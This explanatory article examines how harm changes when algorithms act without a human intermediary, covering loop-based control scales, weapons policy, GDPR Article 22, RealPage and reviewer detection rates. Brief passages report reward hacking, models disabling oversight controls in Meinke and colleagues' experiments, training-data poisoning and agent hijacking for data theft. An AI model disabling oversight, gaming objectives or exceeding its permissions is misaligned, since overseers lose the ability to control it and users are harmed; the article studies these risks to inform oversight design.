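# Directness of Impact: How Harm Changes When Algorithms Act Without a Human Intermediary

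## What it means for an algorithm to act directly

Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. Software that acts on its own output, such as by placing a trade or deleting a post, has a more direct impact than software that advises people by suggesting the trade or flagging the post. Several researchers on AI risk argue that harm grows as human involvement between a system's output and its effect decreases. They now worry mostly about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools such as a browser or a payment service. But a trading program or a benefits computer that follows fixed rules can act just as directly.

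A customer tells an online shop that a parcel worth £80 never arrived. The shop feeds the message, the order record and the courier's tracking data into software. It can set up the software either to recommend a refund to a clerk or to pay the refund directly.

| Step | Software that recommends | Software that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Refund £80, parcel lost" appears on the clerk's screen | The same line, as an instruction to the payment service |
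| Decision | The clerk agrees, changes the amount, refuses, or asks the customer for more | No separate step |
| Execution | The clerk presses a button and the payment service sends the money | The payment service sends the money |
| Effect | The customer has £80 | The customer has £80 |
| Correction | Someone notices a mistake and the shop tries to recover the money | The same, except that nobody has looked at the case before |

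The decision step disappears, along with the wait between output and execution. The clerk was a human intermediary, a person who can approve, change or stop a system's output before it takes effect. The clerk's screen was a checkpoint, a point at which someone or something can still block an action before it takes effect.

Mistakes can still be corrected afterwards in both versions, but without a clerk, every mistake has to be corrected this way, not just those the clerk missed. This works only if somebody notices the mistake. A customer who wrongly gets nothing will write again, but one who wrongly gets £80 has little reason to.

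The £80 is as hard to recover when a clerk approves the payment as when it goes out automatically. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. The clerk adds a chance to refuse the payment before it is made, when refusing takes almost no effort.

Many arrangements fall in between, so directness comes in degrees. The software might pay refunds under £30 and leave the rest to the clerk, or pay everything while the clerk watches with a stop button. People who approve decisions are said to be in the loop, those who only watch are on the loop, and those who are absent are out of the loop.

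### Where the definition comes from

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, set out four characteristics that tend to increase what they call the agency of an algorithmic system. Directness is one of them, and they define it by the absence of "mediation or intervention by a human". The other three are:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
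- Goal-directedness: how far the system behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far the system's decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or its predictions reach a long way ahead.

The more of these characteristics a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency Chan and colleagues ascribe to it. In their example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the notes, while a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. Several characteristics increase together in that example, which is realistic but makes it hard to tell what directness contributes on its own. If the refund software follows a single rule (the courier reports the parcel lost, so pay the customer), it acts with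 full directness even though it plans nothing and somebody has specified every step.

The more familiar word for this is autonomy. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics, but they avoid the word because it combines things they want to distinguish. Their example is the factory robot, which on this account is autonomous but has no agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they make.

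The example is puzzling because a robot that welds a car door with nobody approving each weld seems to act very directly. One explanation is that agency requires the characteristics in combination, and the robot has only one of them. Another is that "the world" in the definition means more than the product on the line, in which case the robot doesn't act directly either. The emphasis on the factory walls suggests the second reading. The first is more useful, though, because the second makes the reach of an action part of directness, when a designer can change the two separately.

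### The missing link to harm

Chan and colleagues attribute three groups of harms to increasing agency as a whole, not to directness by itself. The first is systemic and delayed harm, where many small decisions add up. They mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. The second is the loss of collective control, either because people lose power altogether or because power concentrates among those who build the systems. The third is harm that nobody has identified yet. Here they discuss reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers never intended. Their example is a program that drove a boat in circles to score points in a racing game and never finished the race.

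All of these could happen with a human intermediary. Rents could rise in step even if a property manager clicked "accept" on each one. The boat example illustrates goal-directedness, as the authors note.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the four characteristics to decide which products on the market counted as agentic, and restated directness as acting "with little to no human mediation". It also noted that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. This comparison describes a shorter route to harm but leaves open whether more harm results.

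In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users cede more control. They collected statements about agents from research, surveys, news and product marketing, grouped them under values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety, and judged how each value fares as autonomy increases. They sorted the arguments carefully but did not measure harm. Their scale of autonomy also differs from directness. It runs from a model whose output does not affect the program's flow to one that writes and executes new code. A system at the top of the scale could still need a person's approval before running anything, while one near the bottom could delete accounts without human oversight.

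Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come nearest to putting a value on the intermediary. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and they define "mediated" environments as those in which an agent influences the outside world only through people. They then grade efficacy, meaning causal impact, from 0 to 5. An agent with constrained powers scores 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one, where it acts without a person in between. An agent with intermediate powers scores 3 in a mediated environment. So taking out the person counts for as much as moving up one grade in power. But the authors offer these grades as rough heuristics whose weights may need adjusting, and they assume the effect of mediation that one would want to demonstrate. (It is also unclear where a refund goes,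 since an automatic payment involves neither a simulation nor a tangible object.)

The argument that directness increases harm therefore has to be pieced together from work on trading, public benefits, content moderation and agents, most of which does not use the word "directness."

### Capability, speed, scale and permissions

It helps to separate directness from other things that tend to change at the same time. A shop that removes its clerk has often also just bought better software, opened the service to more customers and connected it to more accounts. If losses then rise, the clerk's removal may have little to do with the increase.

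How directly a system acts is separate from its capability, which is how well it does the task. Two refund programs can act equally directly, both paying without a clerk, while one judges 90 claims in 100 correctly and the other 99. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the role the designer leaves to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction to governance: an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Even a single product can act at different levels of directness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to set up agents for routine office work. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically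 can run in the background without it.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high autonomy score may reflect the agent's ability and provide very little information about who checks its work.

Speed is how soon an action follows its trigger. One program pays refunds within a second and another pays them in a batch at midnight, both without a clerk. Scale is the number of actions. A village shop with five refunds a week and a marketplace with 100,000 can both pay them automatically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention speed, scale and reversibility as dimensions that someone could add to their grades.

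Permissions are what a system is allowed to affect. Two refund programs may both work without a person's approval, but one may send at most £50 back to the card that paid, while the other may send any sum to any account. The chapter on loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists permissions as a feature of the deployment, along with access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) and criticality (how important the systems it deals with are). Safin and Balta show that a system with more reach can have less autonomy. A tool that updates official records, but only when an operator triggers each step, has long reach and low autonomy. A program that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal page has high autonomy but can't alter official records. They call this reach "agency", a word Chan and colleagues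 use differently.

These four are distinct from directness but not independent of it. For example, when fast software passes its output to a slow clerk, money moves only as fast as the clerk works.

### The argument in five premises

The claim compares the same software handling the same cases with and without a human intermediary. The argument that harm grows when the intermediary is removed relies on five premises.

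1. Systems err.
2. A reviewer would have caught some of the errors.
3. Review limits how fast errors accumulate.
4. A person who is present can stop a failure.
5. Removing the person brings no gain that outweighs these losses.

The argument needs the first premise, because without it there is nothing to lose. The second, third and fourth premises describe separate losses, and any one of them is enough for the argument to proceed. Someone who proves that reviewers catch nothing has therefore refuted the second premise but must still answer the third and fourth.

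Premise one would be false if the system made no mistakes on the cases it receives. General-purpose AI is a long way from that. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, relays the report's finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. Mitchell and colleagues add that errors can cascade when an agent works in several steps, each building on the last. But a system that applies a single fixed rule about lost parcels might make too few mistakes to matter.

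Premise two requires that the clerk be able to catch the software's mistakes. It would be false if the clerk approved everything, saw only the recommendation and not the tracking data behind it, or had no information the software lacked and made the same mistakes.

Premise three is easy to confuse with premise two, so consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose the software gets 2 refunds in 100 wrong and the clerk gets through 60 cases a day. Even if the clerk never catches a mistake, only about one wrong refund a day goes out. If the clerk is removed while 6,000 claims are waiting, 120 wrong refunds go out by evening at the same error rate. The premise fails if something else already limits the pace, such as a daily cap on payments or a volume of only 20 claims a day. It also fails if the clerk clicks through thousands of cases in bulk, since the clerk then no longer slows the refunds.

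Premise four concerns a failure that is already under way. Inside Privacy reports a current concern that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. A system's damage potential is how much damage it can do before a person can correct it, and this depends on more than whether someone is present. The premise would be false if one action did all the damage, if the clerk could not tell the failure from ordinary business, or if the clerk could not halt the payments. The clerk's presence would also add nothing if a finance team with an alarm could halt the payments just as quickly.

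Premise five would be false if having a clerk did more harm than good. Clerks turn down some good claims, and they take time. In the invented shop, 5,940 people are still waiting at the end of the first day, and about 5,800 of them are owed their money. Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy, but they list efficiency among the benefits that agents may bring, along with more consistent treatment than people give when they are tired or hungry. A shop could reduce the wait by hiring more clerks, but it would have to pay their wages.

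## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The usual way to sort the arrangements between a clerk who approves every refund and no clerk at all comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three types of control by what a machine does after each task:

- In the loop, or semi-autonomous: the machine stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues.
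- On the loop, or supervised: the machine continues unless a person steps in to halt it.
- Out of the loop, or fully autonomous: the machine continues, and no person can see a failure and stop it in time.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon. If she is in the loop, the agent finds a £180 fare and waits for her approval. If she is on the loop, it starts filling in the airline's forms without waiting, while she watches the screen with a stop button. If she is out of the loop, it buys the ticket overnight and she finds the receipt in the morning.

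Scharre's own example of the third type is a household thermostat, which runs "fully autonomously" while the owner is away. The owner finds out whether it kept the right temperature only after coming home. If the owner were in the living room, they would be on the loop. The type of control therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine. The traveller who leaves the screen to make tea moves from on the loop to out of the loop, although the software is the same.

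How much a pause protects the traveller also depends on what counts as a task. If the task is to find a fare, the agent pauses before any money moves, so the traveller can still stop the purchase. An agent told to book a flight pauses only after paying for the ticket, and the traveller's approval affects only what it does next. This later pause limits the damage to one ticket but can't prevent the first mistake.

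The distinction matters to Scharre because it affects how much damage a system can do. With a human in the loop, a system can do only one task's worth of damage between approvals. With a human on the loop, it can do more, since people need time to notice a failure and decide how to respond. His extreme case with a human out of the loop is a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

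### From undersea arms to weapons

The scale is older than the weapons debate. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed ways to operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Murky water, time delays and noisy connections made it hard to steer every movement by hand, so engineers wanted a computer to do some of the work. An operator of one experimental arm at MIT could start a program that took a nut off a bolt, and could regain control by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

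Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, which later writers reworded. The usual version follows, with the nearest loop position added for each level.

| Level | What the computer does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts | The person does the whole job |
| 2 to 4 | Offers every option, a few options, or one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
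| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Unclear |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when the computer's own rules call for it | On or out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person finds out, while Scharre's scale depends on whether the person can still stop the action. An agent that books a flight and then texts the traveller "flight booked" is at level 7, but the traveller isn't on the loop because the purchase has already gone through.

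A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. One automated travel agent might compare 400 fares by itself but leave the choice and the payment to the traveller. Another might do nothing until the traveller has picked a flight, then handle the whole purchase. Directness mostly concerns the last two stages, but a system that does all the analysis can steer a choice that formally belongs to someone else. Parasuraman et al. also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, as when a traveller approves a flight the machine has picked instead of picking one.

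Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, published in November 2012, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorted robotic weapons into the three loop categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, the same month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's definitions also rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

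The two documents set different thresholds for autonomy, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the directive. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both on and out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's "fully autonomous weapons" covers only those out of the loop and those with so little supervision that the person is effectively out of the loop. An air-defence battery with an alert operator is therefore autonomous under the directive but not fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the think tank where Scharre worked, estimated that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode. Operators of these systems could also physically disable them if they failed to respond to a command to stop.

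The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person in the loop. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that people should stop talking about loops because the word suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. For example, once a person has chosen a target and fired a homing missile, nobody can call it back. CNAS still counts this as a human decision, since a person picked the specific target.

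A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment.

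### Five roles for the user

In weapons policy, the question is whether an operator can stop an attack. Designers of AI agents have more room to vary what the user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates its five user roles with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, keeping the agent's model, tools and instructions the same for all five. The table applies the roles to the Lisbon trip.

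| User's role | What happens to the booking | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The traveller searches and books. The agent suggests dates or summarises hotel reviews when she asks. | Nothing happens without her |
| Collaborator | They edit one plan together. The agent compares flights while she looks for a hotel. | She can take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and books, and asks whether she prefers an early arrival or a lower fare. | She can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
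| Approver | The agent picks everything. It stops when it needs a password, or at actions she marked beforehand, such as payments. | She can refuse the actions that reach her |
| Observer | The agent books the whole trip and works around any obstacle. | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

These roles don't match the loop positions exactly. The approver role is the second-highest level of autonomy, although its name suggests a person in the loop. A consultant reviews the plan before the agent starts, whereas an approver is shown it only for information, and the agent goes ahead unless it hits a blocker or an action that needs consent. If the traveller forgot to mark hotel bookings as needing consent, the agent can choose a non-refundable room without asking. Even if told to seek approval for anything consequential, an agent may have trouble working out which actions are consequential.

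The observer at the top of the scale still has an off-switch. A traveller in this role is on the loop while watching the log and out of it while asleep. The switch can only halt all activity, so a traveller who presses it between the outbound and return bookings will have a flight to Lisbon but no flight back.

Users also have to know which role they are in. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A user may not know that a system's design lets her intervene.

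### Where the scale is hard to apply

**Approval by timeout.** Suppose the agent sends the traveller the £180 fare and buys it after fifteen minutes unless she objects. This is level 6 on the list of ten. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), which proposes a five-grade scale of autonomy for AI agents in financial institutions, classes it as on the loop. That seems right, because the agent treats silence as consent. It is safer than ordinary supervision in one respect, since she can object before the money moves, but it only works if she sees the message. If her phone is off for the fifteen minutes, she is out of the loop for that purchase, whereas an agent that needed her approval would still be waiting for it.

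**A daily log.** Suppose the agent books travel for a whole company and an employee reads the list of bookings each evening. Narayanan and Nagaraj put this one grade higher than the timeout and call it "supervised autonomy", a confusing term because Scharre uses nearly the same words for a person who can halt the machine while it runs. The employee can't stop any of today's bookings. She may be able to reverse them if the company buys only fares with free cancellation for 24 hours, and she can stop the agent from repeating today's mistakes tomorrow. So she is out of the loop for each booking, but her daily review limits how long an error can recur.

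(Narayanan and Nagaraj also score each agent's potential impact from 1 to 10. An agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker is their benchmark for 5, and one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation is their benchmark for 10. Both scores feed into their measure of risk. An agent that loses its approver can therefore rise on both, which assumes the link between directness and harm twice over.)

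**Approval of a plan.** The traveller may approve "direct flight on Thursday, hotel near the venue, under £600 in total" and leave the rest to the agent. She is in the loop for the plan. For the steps, she is on the loop if she watches the agent and out of the loop if she doesn't. As with the homing missile, the person chooses the target and the machine does the rest. The more the plan specifies, the more protection her approval gives. The budget rules out a £1,100 fare, but the agent could still book a ticket in a misspelt name, which may cost as much to fix as a new one.

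The level of human control can differ from one action to the next. An AI travel agent might search without asking, reserve a seat while the traveller watches, and pay only with her approval. The CNAS presentation recommends asking about the level of control separately for each task. A self-driving car stops, goes and changes lanes by itself, but presumably a person still chooses the destination. For the travel agent, "human in the loop" describes only the payment. If the agent types the traveller's passport number into a fraudulent website during the search, the harm is done before it asks for her approval.

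### When approval is only nominal

All of these positions describe what a person is able to do. A person who can refuse may never do so, and then the review is nominal, meaning it almost never changes the outcome. Human Rights Watch accounted for this in 2012 when it counted barely supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the same concern about approvers who stop paying attention, and leaves the remedy as an open question.

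Nominal review is hard to recognise from the approval rate alone. A clerk who approves 99 of every 100 recommended refunds may not be checking them, or the software may be right 99 times in 100. To tell which, someone has to find the wrong recommendations and see what the clerk did with them. People tend to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it, so a high approval rate is a reason to do this check.

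Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

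An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by hiring someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines on the article. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer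 loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the lender would have to explain a score it hadn't produced, while the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

The ruling applies to a system that looks indirect. SCHUFA doesn't refuse loans itself, and a lender always stands between the score and the applicant. The court looked at how far the lender relied on the score, and the score still counts as the decision if a loan officer follows it nearly every time. But the judgment doesn't set a percentage for relying "strongly" on a score, and it is much less certain how the ruling applies to a lender that weighs the score against payslips and bank statements.

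Britain has since replaced its version of the rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with four new articles. They were introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act addresses the concern about nominal review by counting a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the Act also permits many more automated decisions, and the old restrictions remain mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request, so much of the human involvement comes after the decision and only for people who ask for it.

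In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of digital reforms. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The existing wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a change.

### Rents that landlords were free to refuse

The rent-setting software that Chan and colleagues mention left a person in place for most decisions. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents up together. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but according to the complaint, RealPage made it easier to accept one. The complaint alleges that the software could accept recommendations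 automatically within limits, while property staff had to give a business reason for departing from them. Former employees told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggested rents. RealPage disputes such figures and maintains that its customers set their own prices.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats about $70 a month on average. The estimate depends on the assumptions of an economic model of how landlords would have priced without coordination. No court had established the harm when the Justice Department and RealPage agreed on a proposed settlement in November 2025.

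If the allegations are right, nominal review explains only part of what happened. Even a landlord who studied every recommendation and rejected half of them would be checking whether the rent suited her building, and she benefits when her rent rises along with everyone else's. The harm to tenants comes from many landlords' prices moving together, which she can't see in any single recommendation. More careful review would probably not have prevented it. The settlement puts limits on the software instead of relying on landlords to review its recommendations more closely. It restricts the use of competitors' private data, requires that the lease data used to train the software's models be at least a year old, and provides for a monitor.

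A system can therefore do serious harm even when people decide at every step. An intermediary protects others only if she can see the harm and has a reason to prevent it. Removing the intermediaries might still make things worse, but nobody has compared these landlords with similar ones whose software set every rent automatically.

### Whether anyone should build the top level

Some researchers think developers should not build fully autonomous systems. The two papers that argue this most directly define full autonomy differently, but both definitions require more than acting without human approval. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define it as a system that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible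 human oversight. The program that refunds £80 whenever a courier reports a parcel lost doesn't write its own code or develop its own objectives, so both proposals would allow it to run without a clerk.

Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents because people lose control over them. At each lower level of autonomy, people still decide something, such as which functions the agent can use. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could get around whatever limits people had set. They also worry that one failure could lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and has it send out confidential information can use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find further victims. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, though they say the balance of risk and benefit still depends on the task and on what the people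 involved do.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. The most serious is that a system able to replace its goals might adopt one that threatens humanity. As evidence, they cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal. Another argument is that a small number of poisoned training examples, sometimes fewer than 50, can make a model misbehave in ways an attacker chose. They also point to a sharp rise in AI incidents since early 2023. This is weak evidence because the count comes from media reports and would rise with the number of users and journalists' interest even if each system became safer. Several of the other arguments, such as those about bias and job losses, also apply to systems that only advise people.

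Adewumi and colleagues also respond to six counterarguments. One is that people slow down progress that would benefit society. They reply that removing people from the process leaves those people without a meaningful contribution, which is a concern about human dignity and doesn't show that the faster system would do more harm. Another is that developers already have effective safety methods, including one whose creators reported a 95% reduction in harmful outputs. They answer that such methods guarantee nothing. This is true, but human oversight doesn't either, so they would need to show that it catches what the other methods miss. Their own argument about blind trust makes this harder to show, because if people accept AI decisions without evaluating them, some overseers will too.

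*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives two circumstances in which an agent without user involvement might be justified, though it says the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The material may be so complex that users introduce errors the agent would have avoided, or the agent may work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The second exception is largely consistent with the case against full autonomy, because a closed environment limits what the agent can do. The first directly challenges that case, and the question can only be settled by comparing results with and without the user on each task.

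It is also unclear where the proposal draws the line. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts an agent at the top level if it can create and execute new code, which ordinary coding assistants now do routinely. If that is enough, the proposal rules out a large class of popular products. If an agent must also act "beyond predefined constraints" to be ruled out, a coding assistant confined to one folder is acceptable, and the proposal is really about permissions. A developer could then comply with it and still remove every human approval inside the folder.

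Adewumi and colleagues would let developers and others involved choose the form of oversight for each use. This flexibility is sensible because the uses differ so much, but it also means a company could nominally satisfy the proposal by paying someone to click "accept".

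## What a human reviewer catches before an action takes effect

We can estimate how many wrong actions a reviewer prevents by treating her as a filter. Suppose a system proposes N actions, a share p of them are wrong, and the reviewer stops a share d of the wrong ones (her detection rate). Then N·p wrong actions take effect without review, and N·p·(1−d) take effect with it.

With invented numbers for the refund example, the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of these mistakes stops 120 and lets 80 through. If the shop removes her, all 200 go through, two and a half times as many.

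Removing the clerk multiplies the mistakes that take effect by 1/(1−d), where d is the share she catches, so the multiple depends only on her. If she catches 10% of the 200 mistakes, 180 get past her and removing her adds only 20. If she catches none, her review changes nothing. If she catches 95%, only 10 get past her, and removing her multiplies the mistakes by 20. Small differences therefore matter more between good reviewers than between poor ones. A clerk whose catch rate falls from 95% to 90% lets through twice as many mistakes, while one whose rate falls from 15% to 10% lets through about 6% more.

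The detection rate is different from accuracy. A clerk who approves all of these refunds is right about 98% of them but has a detection rate of zero.

The formula also assumes that the clerk sees every case. If the software pays refunds under £30 by itself and half the mistakes are in that group, a clerk who catches 60% of the mistakes that reach her stops only 30% of the total. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 190 of the 200 mistakes cost the shop £80 each and the other ten cost £2,000 each. A clerk who only looks hard at large sums might catch those ten and nothing else. Her detection rate would be 5%, but she would save £20,000 of the £35,200 at stake. Finally, the formula leaves out the valid refunds she refuses, which can outweigh the mistakes she catches.

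### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

Someone reviewing a good system rarely sees a mistake, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it also affects trained radiologists and security officers.

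Some later figures are worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where targets appeared in at most 10% of trials. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the highest rates on record, not typical ones, and rarity is not the only reason a tumour or a weapon is hard to see.

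People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that searchers answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, tracked how often their minds wandered, and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets.

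The effect is hard to remove. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one, adding short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback on people's answers, helped them detect more rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the monetary rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still affected their performance more than the reward did.

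If the same thing happens to people who review software, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes as the software improves. At the 2005 rates, if half of 10,000 actions are wrong, the reviewer misses 350 of the 5,000 mistakes. If 1% are wrong, she misses 30 of 100. Better software is still worth having because far fewer mistakes get through. But removing the reviewer multiplies the harm by about 14 in the first case and by a little over 3 in the second.

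The size of the effect may well be different for a clerk, though, because she isn't searching a picture and can compare a claim with the tracking data line by line.

### When the machine has already given an answer

Unlike a baggage screener, who forms her own view of the bag, someone who reviews recommendations usually sees the machine's answer first and may accept it even when the evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias.

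Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored the systems better. People with it missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

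Dratsch and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring d in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Radiologists could be right in those cases only by rejecting the suggestion, so these percentages work as detection rates. They probably exaggerate the effect of the suggestion a little, because radiologists also misclassify some images without help.

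Experience more than doubled the detection rate, but even the experts failed to correct over half of the wrong suggestions. They were doing the job they had trained for and could see the full image.

Governments often assume that officials will do better than this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies also cause harm, because a nominal safeguard makes it easier to justify a flawed algorithm and shifts the blame for its mistakes onto the official who signed off. He proposes that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before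 it adopts the algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

He surveyed what the policies say but didn't measure detection rates in the agencies that follow them. His conclusion therefore depends on how well laboratory results apply in offices. But his proposal doesn't depend on an exact match, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

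An obvious response to a weak reviewer is to add another. If each of two clerks catches 60% of mistakes and their misses are independent, both miss a given mistake 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Of the 200 wrong refunds, 32 would get through instead of 80.

The misses are unlikely to be independent if both clerks look at the same screen. Suppose that 60 of the 200 mistakes can't be seen there, for example because the courier scanned the wrong parcel as lost. The first clerk then catches 120 of the 140 visible mistakes, and an equally good colleague catches about 17 of the remaining 20. The 3 visible mistakes they both miss and the 60 invisible ones lead to 63 wrong refunds, nearly twice as many as if the misses were independent. The second clerk would catch more mistakes by ringing the courier than by reading the same record again.

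People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking. That could be why paired searchers did not find more of the rare targets, though other explanations are possible.

A single reviewer is also limited by what they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves only an agent's high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command.

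### Detection rates for AI agents

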